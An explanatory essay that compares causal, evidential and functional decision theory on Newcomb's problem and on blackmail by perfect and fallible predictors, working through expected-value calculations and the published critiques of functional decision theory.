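# Why causal decision theory pays a blackmailer, and how predictors can exploit it

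## Decision theories and predictors

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the consequences. One of its harder cases involves a blackmailer who holds a secret whose release would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. She predicts people perfectly and sends a letter demanding $1,000 only to a victim who will pay, so a victim who would refuse never receives one. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account of rational choice, nevertheless requires a victim who has received the letter to pay, because paying then costs less than having the secret released.

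To see what has gone wrong here, if anything has, one needs the theory's exact rule and the rules of its two main rivals.

### Three rules for choosing

All three rules rank acts by expected value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values studying and passing at 1, studying and failing at −8, passing without studying at 5, and failing without studying at −2. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study, even though not studying is better if she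 is going to pass and also if she is going to fail. Considering those two cases separately ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing.

The sums need a probability for each outcome *if* she does the act, and the three theories differ over what that "if" means.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an act as evidence about how things stand. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, given that she performs it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The two theories give the same result for the student, because studying is evidence of passing only insofar as it causes passing.

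Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. An agent who follows it chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in her own head, and everywhere someone predicts it accurately. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) illustrates this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. An accurate prediction of an agent's choice is related to that choice in roughly the way one calculator's result is related to the other's.

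The same paper gives CDT as a formula:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

Here P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. V is value, E is its expectation, and *x* is what the agent has observed. The paper measures value in dollars throughout, so losing $1,000,000 is exactly a thousand times as bad as losing $1,000.

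The "do" operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It works in three steps:

1. Set the act to *a*.
2. Follow the arrows that lead out of the act, and recompute every variable they reach.
3. Leave everything else as it was, including whatever would normally have caused the act.

Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes the same idea more simply, as taking the universe as it is when the agent acts, changing only the agent's physical act, and running the laws of physics forward.

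This differs from ordinary conditioning, in which one learns that something is so. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) contrasts the probability of an event given that X has some value with its probability when someone sets X to that value from outside. The mathematical difference is small. A causal graph splits the agent's probability distribution into a product of factors, each giving the probability of one variable given its direct causes. Intervening on a variable deletes its factor, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, because its usual causes no longer affect it. The operation has no meaning without a graph, so a CDT agent needs beliefs about what causes what. An EDT agent doesn't need them, because her formula has "Act = *a*" where CDT's has "do(Act = *a*)".

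The standard illustration is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Learning that someone smokes is therefore bad news about her health. However, do(smoke) removes the arrow from lesion to smoking, so the probability of cancer doesn't change. A CDT agent who enjoys smoking will therefore smoke, while an EDT agent, on the simplest reading of EDT, will abstain. The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of reasoning "managing the news". Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the test is rather unfair, because nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so the correlation that leads them to abstain would not exist.

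FDT keeps the "do" operation but applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure instead of to her action. She maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)), and her action follows from that output, along with anything else that depends on it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, summarise the advice as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In the smoking case the FDT agent smokes, since a lesion does not run her reasoning or predict it.

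A given procedure with a given input has only one possible output, so an FDT agent who imagines a different one is imagining something mathematically impossible, and nobody has a general method for working out what else would be different in that case. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and later published the report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the account is wrong. In the cases that follow, what depends on the agent's procedure is usually clear enough that we can work out the verdicts without a general theory.

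### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case on which these theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, meaning someone who forecasts the agent's choice in advance and acts on the forecast, has put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to take B alone. She has been right 99% of the time, and she has already left. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

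Suppose a CDT agent thinks B is full with probability *p*. The contents of B are not downstream of her act, so *p* is the same whichever act she sets:

- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which equals *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for every value of *p*, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison. An agent who knows that she follows CDT will realise that B is almost certainly empty, but she will still take both boxes and usually leave with $1,000.

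For an EDT agent the accuracy is what matters. If she one-boxes, B is 99% likely to be full, and the expected sum is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, B is 99% likely to be empty, and she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for EDT's one-boxing. This seems to be a slip, since the 99% they use gives $990,000, the figure they print for FDT.)

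The FDT agent gets the same two sums by different reasoning, so she also takes one box. When she sets her procedure's output to "one box", the prediction changes along with the act, because the predictor was in effect working out that same output.

None of this requires a near-perfect predictor. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates that EDT favours one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

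The predictor's method does matter, however. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has a variant in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor goes by eye colour alone. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the forecast would have been the same whatever she decided. An EDT agent who knows this should also take both, because she can already infer that B is empty and her choice gives her no further evidence. Neal makes the same point about a contestant who knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy student. EDT and CDT really conflict only if the agent cannot work out the forecast in advance from what she knows about herself.

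Neal defends two-boxing against any predictor who works from statistical patterns, but makes an exception for near-perfect predictors. Neal argues that such accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and that if the simulation is conscious, the agent cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice does cause the million to go into the box, and CDT itself then recommends one-boxing. This way out for CDT depends on a contested view of consciousness and on one account of how the predictor works. The usual treatment of CDT, in which the act has no influence on the prediction, assumes that the agent knows she is not a simulation.

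By Neal's count the argument over Newcomb's problem has gone on for fifty-seven years without a consensus.

### Acts, dispositions and policies

Part of the trouble is that people ask two different questions about the agent. One is which act is best now that the predictor has gone and the money is either in place or not. The other is which disposition, or settled tendency to choose in a certain way, is best to have.

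The case for CDT is strong when the question is which act is best now. Schwarz's textbook describes a hypothetical friend who has seen inside box B and can signal which choice would leave the agent with more money. She would signal "both" whether B is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice without receiving it. It would be odd to ignore a well-informed friend who wants the agent to do well. One-boxers reply that they, not two-boxers, end up rich.

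CDT agents agree with one-boxers about the best disposition to have, provided the question comes up before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent a binding commitment, a step that fixes a later choice in advance. If it ties her to one box and takes effect before the prediction, she will want it, since it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and, on the figures above, raises her expected sum from $11,000 to $990,000. If it takes effect after the prediction, it costs her the $1,000 in box A. So CDT can consistently recommend becoming a one-boxer before the prediction and taking both boxes afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a way of reconciling the two camps, since it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box although one-boxing itself is irrational.

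The blackmail letter has the same structure. A payer is an agent disposed to pay on receiving the letter, and a refuser is one disposed not to pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) points out that a victim who follows CDT must pay once the threat is in motion, yet anyone using CDT to design an agent for that situation would build a refuser.

How much a disposition is worth depends on whether the predictor can detect it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes this exact by asking what would happen if an official could get a whole population to follow a particular theory. Sjölander assumes that people have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to one-box. A CDT population then does better than an EDT population only if the switch to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by less than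 the small prize divided by the large one, which is one in a thousand for prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. A predictor who looks only at age, sex and education would not detect the switch, and the CDT population would be $1,000 richer per person. A predictor who picks up traces of the reasoning itself, for instance in eye movements or neural activity, could easily detect the switch, and the CDT population would then do far worse.

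A disposition can be written out in full as a policy, a rule that says, for each thing the agent might observe, what she will do. In the ordinary Newcomb problem she learns nothing relevant before choosing, so a policy is just an act. It becomes something more when box B is transparent as well. In that version the predictor fills B if and only if she expects the agent to leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. There are two possible observations and two possible acts, which makes four policies. At 99% accuracy they are worth:

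| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

An agent choosing from this table before the prediction would pick the top row. CDT and EDT agents who are already looking at a full box B see only a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and take both boxes. The EDT agent does so because, with the million in plain view, her act is no longer evidence about anything that matters. Only the FDT agent still leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects whole policies, though they think the difference shows up only in some problems with several agents.

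A blackmail letter is also something the agent observes before she acts. Her possible policies are to pay if it comes or to refuse if it comes. Soares and Fallenstein describe a modified CDT that would compare these policies, choose refusal, and still refuse after the letter arrived. Ordinary CDT takes the letter's arrival as given and compares only the acts still available to her.

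## A blackmail letter from a perfect predictor

The original versions of this blackmail problem are in two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of safe AI. In both, the blackmailer perfectly predicts what her victim will do and cannot call off her threat.

### The virus and the program

Soares and Fallenstein call their version Counterfactual Blackmail. The victim is an artificial agent that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher known for her honesty gets hold of its source code, which lets her predict its behaviour perfectly. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus would lie dormant for 24 hours and then activate unless the agent had paid $100 million by then. After deploying it, she would send the agent a message proving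 that the virus is out and demanding the money. She is very risk-averse, so she will deploy the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their version Mechanical Blackmail. It is the case described at the outset, in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and publication of a secret would cost each side $1,000,000. She has a program that will publish the secret online. Once it is running, only the victim can stop it, by wiring her the money within 24 hours. The program automatically sends the victim a letter when it starts. The blackmailer runs the program if and only if she predicts that the victim will pay on receiving the letter.

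Only the victim can stop the program, so the blackmailer has no further choice to make after the letter goes out. The victim therefore knows for certain what will happen if she pays and what will happen if she doesn't. She can't call the blackmailer's bluff, as someone facing an ordinary threat might, by reasoning that the blackmailer would rather keep quiet than incriminate herself.

### Paying under CDT and EDT

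In the case of the program, events happen in this order:

1. The victim has a disposition to pay or to refuse on receiving a letter.
2. The blackmailer studies the victim and predicts which she will do.
3. If she predicts payment, she starts the program, and the letter goes out.
4. The victim reads the letter and acts.
5. The program publishes the information unless the victim has paid.

The disposition in step 1 causes both the prediction and the act, so the two always agree even though neither causes the other.

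A CDT agent who has the letter begins by conditioning on it. The letter goes out only when the program is running, so she is now certain that it is running. She then applies the "do" operation to her act, which cuts the arrow from her disposition to the act and leaves the prediction and the letter as they were. The only thing downstream of the act is the damage:

- do(pay): the program stops, and she loses $1,000.
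- do(refuse): the program publishes, and she loses $1,000,000.

Paying is better by $999,000, so she pays. The trading agent, if it follows CDT, compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of at least $150 million and also pays. Soares and Fallenstein summarize its reasoning as, "Paying up is bad, but refusing is worse, so I'll pay up." Neither calculation uses the predictor's accuracy. A CDT agent would pay any demand smaller than the damage, even $999,999 to stop the program.

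An EDT agent does no better, even though she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. She too has read the letter, and she judges each act by what she should expect given both the letter *and* the act. Given the letter and payment, she expects to lose $1,000.

A perfect predictor never sends the letter to someone who would refuse, so the probability of receiving the letter and refusing is zero. The usual definition of conditional probability would then require dividing by zero, which leaves the value of refusing undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares handle this by ignoring acts of probability zero, so paying is the only option left. Schwarz objects to this treatment in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says many philosophers think that probabilities conditional on such events can make sense, and he doesn't see why an act with an undefined value should lose to an act with a defined one.

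The EDT agent pays when she gets the letter, no matter who is right. If we allow the conditional probability, the letter still means that the program is running, so refusing comes with a loss of $1,000,000. The loss is the same if the blackmailer has even a minute chance of error. Before any letter came, she would have been delighted to learn that she was a refuser, but once she has the letter, refusing can no longer be evidence that the program isn't running.

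### Why the letter arrives

The blackmailer gains $1,000 if she runs the program against a payer, loses $1,000,000 if she runs it against a refuser, and breaks even if she does nothing. She can tell payers from refusers without error, so letters go to all payers and no refusers.

Let *a* be the chance that a payer gets a letter and *b* the chance that a refuser does. Let *c* be the demand and *L* the damage to the victim. Each time a blackmailer considers writing to her, a payer expects to lose *a* × *c* and a refuser *b* × *L*. With a perfect predictor *a* is 1 and *b* is 0:

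| | Virus | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Demand (*c*) | $100 million | $1,000 |
| Damage to the victim (*L*) | At least $150 million | $1,000,000 |
| Payer's loss per encounter | $100 million | $1,000 |
| Refuser's loss per encounter | $0 | $0 |
| Payer's loss over 1,000 encounters | $100 billion | $1,000,000 |
| Refuser's loss over 1,000 encounters | $0 | $0 |

After a thousand encounters with the program, the person who pays has handed over as much money as a single publication of her secret would have cost her, while the person who refuses still has her money and her secret.

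These have to be separate encounters, and no blackmailer can learn how the victim treated an earlier one. Otherwise refusing now would cause fewer letters later, which a CDT agent would count in favour of refusing. Schwarz rules this out in his version by making the victim certain that she will never face a similar situation again. It may be easier to think of a thousand victims, each of whom meets one blackmailer.

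Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that CDT and EDT give blackmailers an incentive to exploit people who follow those theories. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a critic of FDT, grants in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that it is better to be disposed to refuse, but denies that this makes refusing rational for someone who already has the letter.

### FDT's calculation

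An FDT agent uses the letter differently. A CDT agent takes it as information about the world and updates her beliefs. For an FDT agent, the letter determines which output of her decision procedure she is now choosing. Her procedure might receive "letter" as its input, or it might receive "no letter", and it has an output for each. With the letter in front of her, she is choosing the output for "letter", which is the very thing the blackmailer set out to predict. She compares two settings:

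- Her procedure outputs "pay" on receiving a letter. The blackmailer foresees this and runs the program. The letter arrives, the agent pays, and she loses $1,000.
- Her procedure outputs "refuse" on receiving a letter. The blackmailer foresees this too and leaves the program alone. No letter arrives, the agent's procedure runs on the input "no letter" instead, and she loses nothing.

Refusing is better by $1,000. The size of the damage does not affect this difference, because refusers never suffer it. Against a perfect predictor, an FDT agent would refuse to pay even one dollar to prevent a loss of a billion, though this changes once the predictor can err.

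The second setting is odd because the agent is reading a letter, yet she evaluates refusal by imagining that the letter never came. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the complaint that she is ignoring evidence, and they answer that she responds to the evidence by changing which output she intervenes on. They add that agents should consider that they might have observed something different if their action were different. In this case that at least describes the population accurately, since nobody who would refuse gets a letter.

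Soares and Fallenstein explain the same step in a way that may be easier to accept. To decide whether to deploy the virus, the researcher has to predict what the agent would do if it saw that the virus was out. So the agent's reasoning about a deployed virus first matters inside her prediction, before she has deployed anything. The agent acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was really observing the virus or was only part of that prediction.

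An FDT agent therefore never receives a blackmail letter from a perfect predictor. The blackmailer works through the agent's decision in advance, sees that the agent would refuse to pay, and doesn't send the letter.

All this assumes that the blackmailer's prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. If she writes to all dentists because dentists tend to pay, she is like the predictor who went by eye colour, and an FDT dentist should pay. This worry hardly applies to the virus case, since the researcher works from the agent's own source code. Yudkowsky and Soares call their blackmailer a perfect predictor but don't say how she predicts.

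### Does CDT imagine something impossible?

Besides comparing the totals, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent decides by imagining something that cannot happen. Suppose we ask the payer, after she has wired the money, what would have happened if she had refused. She will say that the program would have published her secret. But that would mean the blackmailer had predicted payment and been wrong. A perfect predictor cannot make that mistake, so she paid to avoid a $1,000,000 loss that no one who refuses ever suffers.

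They think causal decision theory goes wrong by changing the act while holding the decision procedure fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 displays 3159 while the sum remains 7336.

Schwarz replies that CDT doesn't ask for this. When we consider what would happen if someone took one box, he says, we imagine that her decision function outputs one-boxing, not that it outputs two-boxing and she takes one box anyway. He thinks this is plausibly true even of Pearl's version of CDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares use, and certainly true of the versions by Lewis and others, which they mostly ignore. On this view, a CDT agent who receives the letter imagines that her decision function outputs "refuse" and that the letter has still come.

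This seems right as far as the mathematics goes. The imagined victim has a procedure that refuses, and she refuses, so only the blackmailer's mistake could be impossible. Whether it is depends on what "perfect" means. If it means that the blackmailer never in fact errs, then her error is just something that doesn't happen, like the consequences of any act that nobody performs. If she is perfect because she runs an exact copy of the victim's procedure, we have to imagine that something went wrong with the copy, which is far-fetched but not contradictory. The mistake is strictly impossible only if the story rules out error by definition. In that case anyone holding the letter will necessarily pay, and it is no longer clear what we are asking when we ask whether she should. Schwarz avoids the issue in his own example by making the blackmailer extremely reliable but not infallible.

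A CDT agent does, however, give full weight to an outcome that she is sure won't occur, which is a weaker form of the charge. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the old story of a man who meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds Death waiting for him there. In their version, Death predicts perfectly which city the agent will be in. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000. Someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin decide where she goes, she has a 50% chance of surviving.

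By their account, a CDT agent turns the coin down. When she compares the two cities, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so whichever city she thinks Death is less likely to visit already seems to offer at least an even chance of escaping him, and the coin adds nothing. Yet she expects Death to find her.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), an essay defending FDT's general approach, goes further, arguing that a CDT agent cannot believe in reliable predictors of herself at all. That overstates the problem. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe her, she believes in the predictor and correctly forecasts her own doom, but doesn't use that belief when she compares her options. Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in such cases, so the coin is unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already suspicious of the theory.

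Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT has the same fault, writing that both kinds of hypothetical "contain impossibilities". CDT agents imagine proving a predictor wrong, though the prediction is always accurate, while FDT agents imagine having observed something else, though their observations always fit their actions. The only difference they claim is practical, namely that FDT agents end up richer.

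### What if a procedure had a different output?

FDT also has to suppose something impossible, that a procedure has a different output from the one it actually has, and this is harder to explain away. If an FDT agent's procedure outputs "refuse" when the letter comes, she can find out that paying is worse only by supposing that it outputs "pay" and working out what else would be different. Philosophers call this kind of supposition a counterpossible.

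Schwarz doubts that anyone knows how to do this. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in order to refute them. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. This way of supposing would be useless to an FDT agent because anything follows from a contradiction. She could conclude both that the letter would come if her procedure paid and that it wouldn't.

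Schwarz also worries that the agent's probabilities would be incoherent. An agent who supposes that her procedure pays presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the procedure does not pay. She is then certain of some claims but not of what follows from them, which breaks the ordinary laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected value from simpler conditions on preference and belief, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

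He also asks whether supposing that FDT gives a certain output for one input changes what it outputs for other inputs. The supposition covers every time and place where FDT receives that input, not just one person's act on one occasion. If FDT paid this blackmailer, would it also pay a different one who made a different threat? If so, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of another act in another problem.

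The philosopher Will MacAskill (2019) makes a similar point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so when he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, it has no atoms, no electrons and nothing of value, which doesn't help anyone decide what to do about a letter. He argues that until somebody says what should follow from such suppositions, FDT is less a new decision theory than "a promissory note".

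Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. FDT's formula needs a graph showing how changes in a procedure's output affect everything else, and they say that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph or whether Pearl's framework can accommodate it. Soares and Fallenstein likewise say that no fully satisfactory formal treatment of counterpossibles exists.

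But Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also faces a narrower question. She needs to work out how this predictor's forecast would change if her output did, and people answer questions like that fairly well without a theory.

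The comparison with an unproved conjecture has some force. An agent who is still deciding doesn't know what her procedure will output, so neither supposition contradicts anything she knows. But this kind of uncertainty tells her only what to expect on *learning* that her procedure refuses, which is EDT's method applied to procedures instead of acts. Bentham's Bulldog shows the problem using a predictor who checks only for a gene correlated with two-boxing. Learning that one's procedure takes one box would be evidence that one lacks the gene, so the repaired theory would recommend taking one box, even though FDT is supposed to ignore such correlations.

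Abram Demski, who defends FDT, comes close to agreeing in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He says that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that a reasoner has not yet settled, has so far produced only something closer to EDT's conditionals than to what FDT needs.

Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition when the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses. Such people exist, so this supposition isn't impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a similar variant, in which the agent imagines having a different decision function. They say that the predictor has forecast her actual function, so she would have to imagine every predictor of that function behaving as if her function were the imagined one, which brings back the original problem.

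This answer looks weak for the blackmail letter. The blackmailer studies her victim before deciding whether to send it, so if the victim had been a refuser all along, the blackmailer would have predicted refusal and left her alone. This ordinary causal reasoning is enough to show that refusers do better, and CDT also implies that it is better to be a refuser. But it doesn't show that someone who already has the letter should refuse. To reach that conclusion, FDT needs its further claim that in choosing what to do, the victim is choosing her procedure's output wherever that output matters.

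### When are two procedures the same?

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, an FDT agent would need to know what else in the world depends on her procedure. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer if its minus sign means what ours does, but if the sign marks a *positive* number in that country, the two calculators do the same sums and write the results differently. The physical processes don't determine which description is correct. Similarly, he says, whether a predictor has run the agent's procedure depends on how we choose to interpret what the predictor did.

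A looser standard creates the opposite problem. On most accounts of computation, one physical process can run many procedures at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure step for step. To imagine a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy plainly has nothing to do with her choice.

Bentham's Bulldog applies the objection to procedures that are similar but not identical. A predictor's model of someone is presumably not an exact copy of her, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no fact of the matter about whether the model's output would differ if her procedure's output did. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT gives no recommendation in almost any case, including Newcomb's problem. A footnote exempts procedures whose outputs agree 100% of the time. A letter from a perfect predictor falls under that exception, so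 it is about the most favourable case for FDT. The objection has more force when the blackmailer is merely good at reading people.

Defenders of FDT have given two answers. One is that CDT has the same problem. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT underspecified too, because it needs a causal graph that treats the agent's act as a single item, whereas an artificial agent's act is the work of many transistors. Demski calls the missing account of counterpossibles a "grave difficulty" that would seem damning if any other theory could avoid it, but thinks CDT can't, because physics is mathematical. Demski doesn't expect others to agree with this readily. Demski's claim is also in tension with Yudkowsky and Soares's concession that Pearl has given a compelling account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nothing comparable exists for FDT.

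The other answer is to change the theory. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that FDT as stated is underdefined and proposes a version without counterpossibles. The agent first works out what CDT recommends and how much following that recommendation is worth. She then looks for processes that match her own decision-making, apart from differences in labelling, and asks which decision rule would be best if the matching process followed it too. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and departs from CDT only if doing so is better for her. The two calculators match, because swapping the signs turns one into the other. The agent can ignore the US economy, because nobody has found a match there that she could use.

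Applied to the virus, these steps appear to lead the agent to refuse. CDT's recommendation costs the agent $100 million. The researcher's copy of the agent's source code follows the same procedure as the agent, and if both follow the rule "refuse on seeing the virus", the researcher never deploys the virus and the agent loses nothing. The essay defends refusing blackmailers in general, but it also says that the pragmatic agent falls back on CDT when others try to extort it by prediction, and CDT recommends paying. It doesn't reconcile the two statements.

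The new version also has no formal test for whether a match is real. An agent has to find out by ordinary means, such as inspecting code, feeding both processes the same inputs, or running randomised trials on someone who claims to be a predictor. Some agents will be better at this than others, and the essay accepts that they may therefore decide differently in the same situation.

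## A blackmail letter from a predictor who can err

A blackmailer who reads people well, but not perfectly, can make two kinds of mistake. She may fail to write to someone who would pay, or she may write to someone who will refuse and let the damage happen. Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor only "for simplicity", and they call it a common misconception that such problems need one. But if refusers sometimes get letters, they sometimes suffer the damage, and refusing may no longer be the better disposition.

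### The cost of refusing

In each encounter a payer still expects to lose *a* × *c* and a refuser *b* × *L*, but *b* is no longer zero. Refusing is the better disposition when

*b* × *L* < *a* × *c*

or, dividing both sides by *a* × *L*, when

*b* / *a* < *c* / *L*

The left side is how often refusers get letters relative to payers, and the right side is the demand as a fraction of the damage. Refusing therefore becomes more attractive as the demand grows relative to the damage.

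| | Program | Virus | A $1 demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (*c*) | $1,000 | $100 million | $1 |
| Damage to the victim (*L*) | $1,000,000 | $150 million | $1,000,000 |
| Chance that a payer gets a letter (*a*) | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Chance that a refuser gets a letter (*b*) | 0.09% | 10% | 0.001% |
| Payer's expected loss | $1,000 | $90 million | $1 |
| Refuser's expected loss | $900 | $15 million | $10 |
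| Refusing is better if *b*/*a* is below | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The rates for the program come from Yudkowsky and Soares, whose blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009. Refusing is still better in their version, but only by $100.

The virus case leaves much more room for error, because the demand is two thirds of the damage. If the researcher were right about payers and refusers alike 90% of the time, a payer would lose six times as much as a refuser on average. The damage is "at least" $150 million in the original story, but it would have to exceed $900 million before paying became the better disposition at these rates. The 90% figure comes from a different example in Soares and Fallenstein, where it is the accuracy of programmers predicting whether their own AI system will cooperate with them.

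The $1 demand is from *On Functional Decision Theory*, where Schwarz says that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay, and that FDT's advice to refuse is insane. He doesn't say exactly how reliable the blackmailer is or how much ruin costs. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wrongly writes to one refuser in 100,000, refusing costs $10 on average to save $1, so FDT also recommends paying. With the same loss, FDT recommends refusing only if fewer than one refuser in a million gets a letter.

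Yudkowsky and Soares misstate the error rate at which FDT's advice changes. They write that the FDT agent refuses when the chance of error is 0.09% but pays when it is 0.011%. But 0.011% is lower than 0.09% and gives a refuser an expected loss of only $110, so she has even more reason to refuse. She should pay only when the error rate is above 0.1%, where the expected loss from refusing exceeds $1,000. They probably meant a probability of 0.0011, which is 0.11% and gives an expected loss of $1,100.

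### Accuracy can mislead

A single accuracy figure is enough to describe the blackmailer if she is equally good at recognising payers and refusers. If she is right about each with probability *R*, then *a* is *R* and *b* is 1 − *R*, and refusing is better when *R* is above *L* / (*L* + *c*). That threshold is 60% for the virus, about 99.9% for the program, and about 99.9999% for the $1 demand.

In Newcomb's problem, an accuracy of just over 50.05% was enough for EDT to favour one box. The program involves the same two sums, $1,000 and $1,000,000, but needs a much better predictor because different people have the large sum at stake. In Newcomb's problem, both one-boxers and two-boxers can win or miss the million, depending on the forecast, whereas under blackmail only refusers can lose it. A payer who is misjudged keeps her $1,000.

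If the blackmailer recognises one group better than the other, her error rates for payers and refusers both matter. Suppose the program's blackmailer still writes to only 0.09% of refusers but now overlooks one payer in five. Her new errors lower a payer's expected loss to $800 but leave a refuser's at $900, so paying becomes the better disposition.

An overall success rate can be even more misleading. If 99% of people are payers, a blackmailer who writes to everyone and always predicts payment is right 99% of the time. But *a* and *b* are both 100%, so refusing gives no protection. Neal likewise requires the predictor in Newcomb's problem to be accurate about each kind of participant separately.

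### What each theory does with the error rates

A CDT agent who has received the letter pays regardless of the error rates. Both *a* and *b* are probabilities that a letter will come, and she already has hers, so neither affects her choice. An EDT agent who has the letter pays for the same reason.

The rates do matter to a CDT agent beforehand, if she can make a binding commitment to refuse that the blackmailer will take into account. The commitment is worth *a* × *c* − *b* × *L* to her. She would pay up to $1,000 for it against a perfect predictor with the program and up to $100 against one with a 0.09% error rate, but against one with a 0.11% error rate she would turn it down even if it were free. At the rates in the table, the trading agent threatened with the virus would pay up to $75 million for such a commitment.

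An FDT agent makes this comparison even after she receives the letter, so she refuses below the threshold and pays above it. If she refuses, she loses the full $1,000,000 knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept this outcome.

For FDT, however, *a* and *b* have to be the chances that *this* victim would get a letter if her procedure had one output or the other. Records of who got letters aren't enough to establish those chances. If a blackmailer writes to all dentists and nobody else, because dentists tend to pay, the records may show that payers get far more letters than refusers. Yet for any one dentist *a* and *b* are equal, and she should pay.

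MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most predictors would be like this. They might go by nationality or past behaviour, and neither involves running the person's decision procedure or anything like it. He concludes that FDT would take both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for the theory. If he is right, FDT will also pay most fallible blackmailers, since a real one would probably go by how rich or nervous her victim seemed. Paying them isn't embarrassing in itself, because refusing would not have kept the letter away, but it means that FDT and CDT would disagree about blackmail much less often than the original cases suggest.

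He also objects that FDT's advice must change abruptly at some point as a crude predictor gradually becomes more sophisticated. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice changes, but has the agent weight her calculation by the probability that the prediction follows her decision process. In the program example, suppose that the prediction is perfect if it follows her process, and that otherwise the letter comes regardless. She should then refuse only if she is more than 99.9% sure that the prediction follows her process. For the virus, the threshold is one third.

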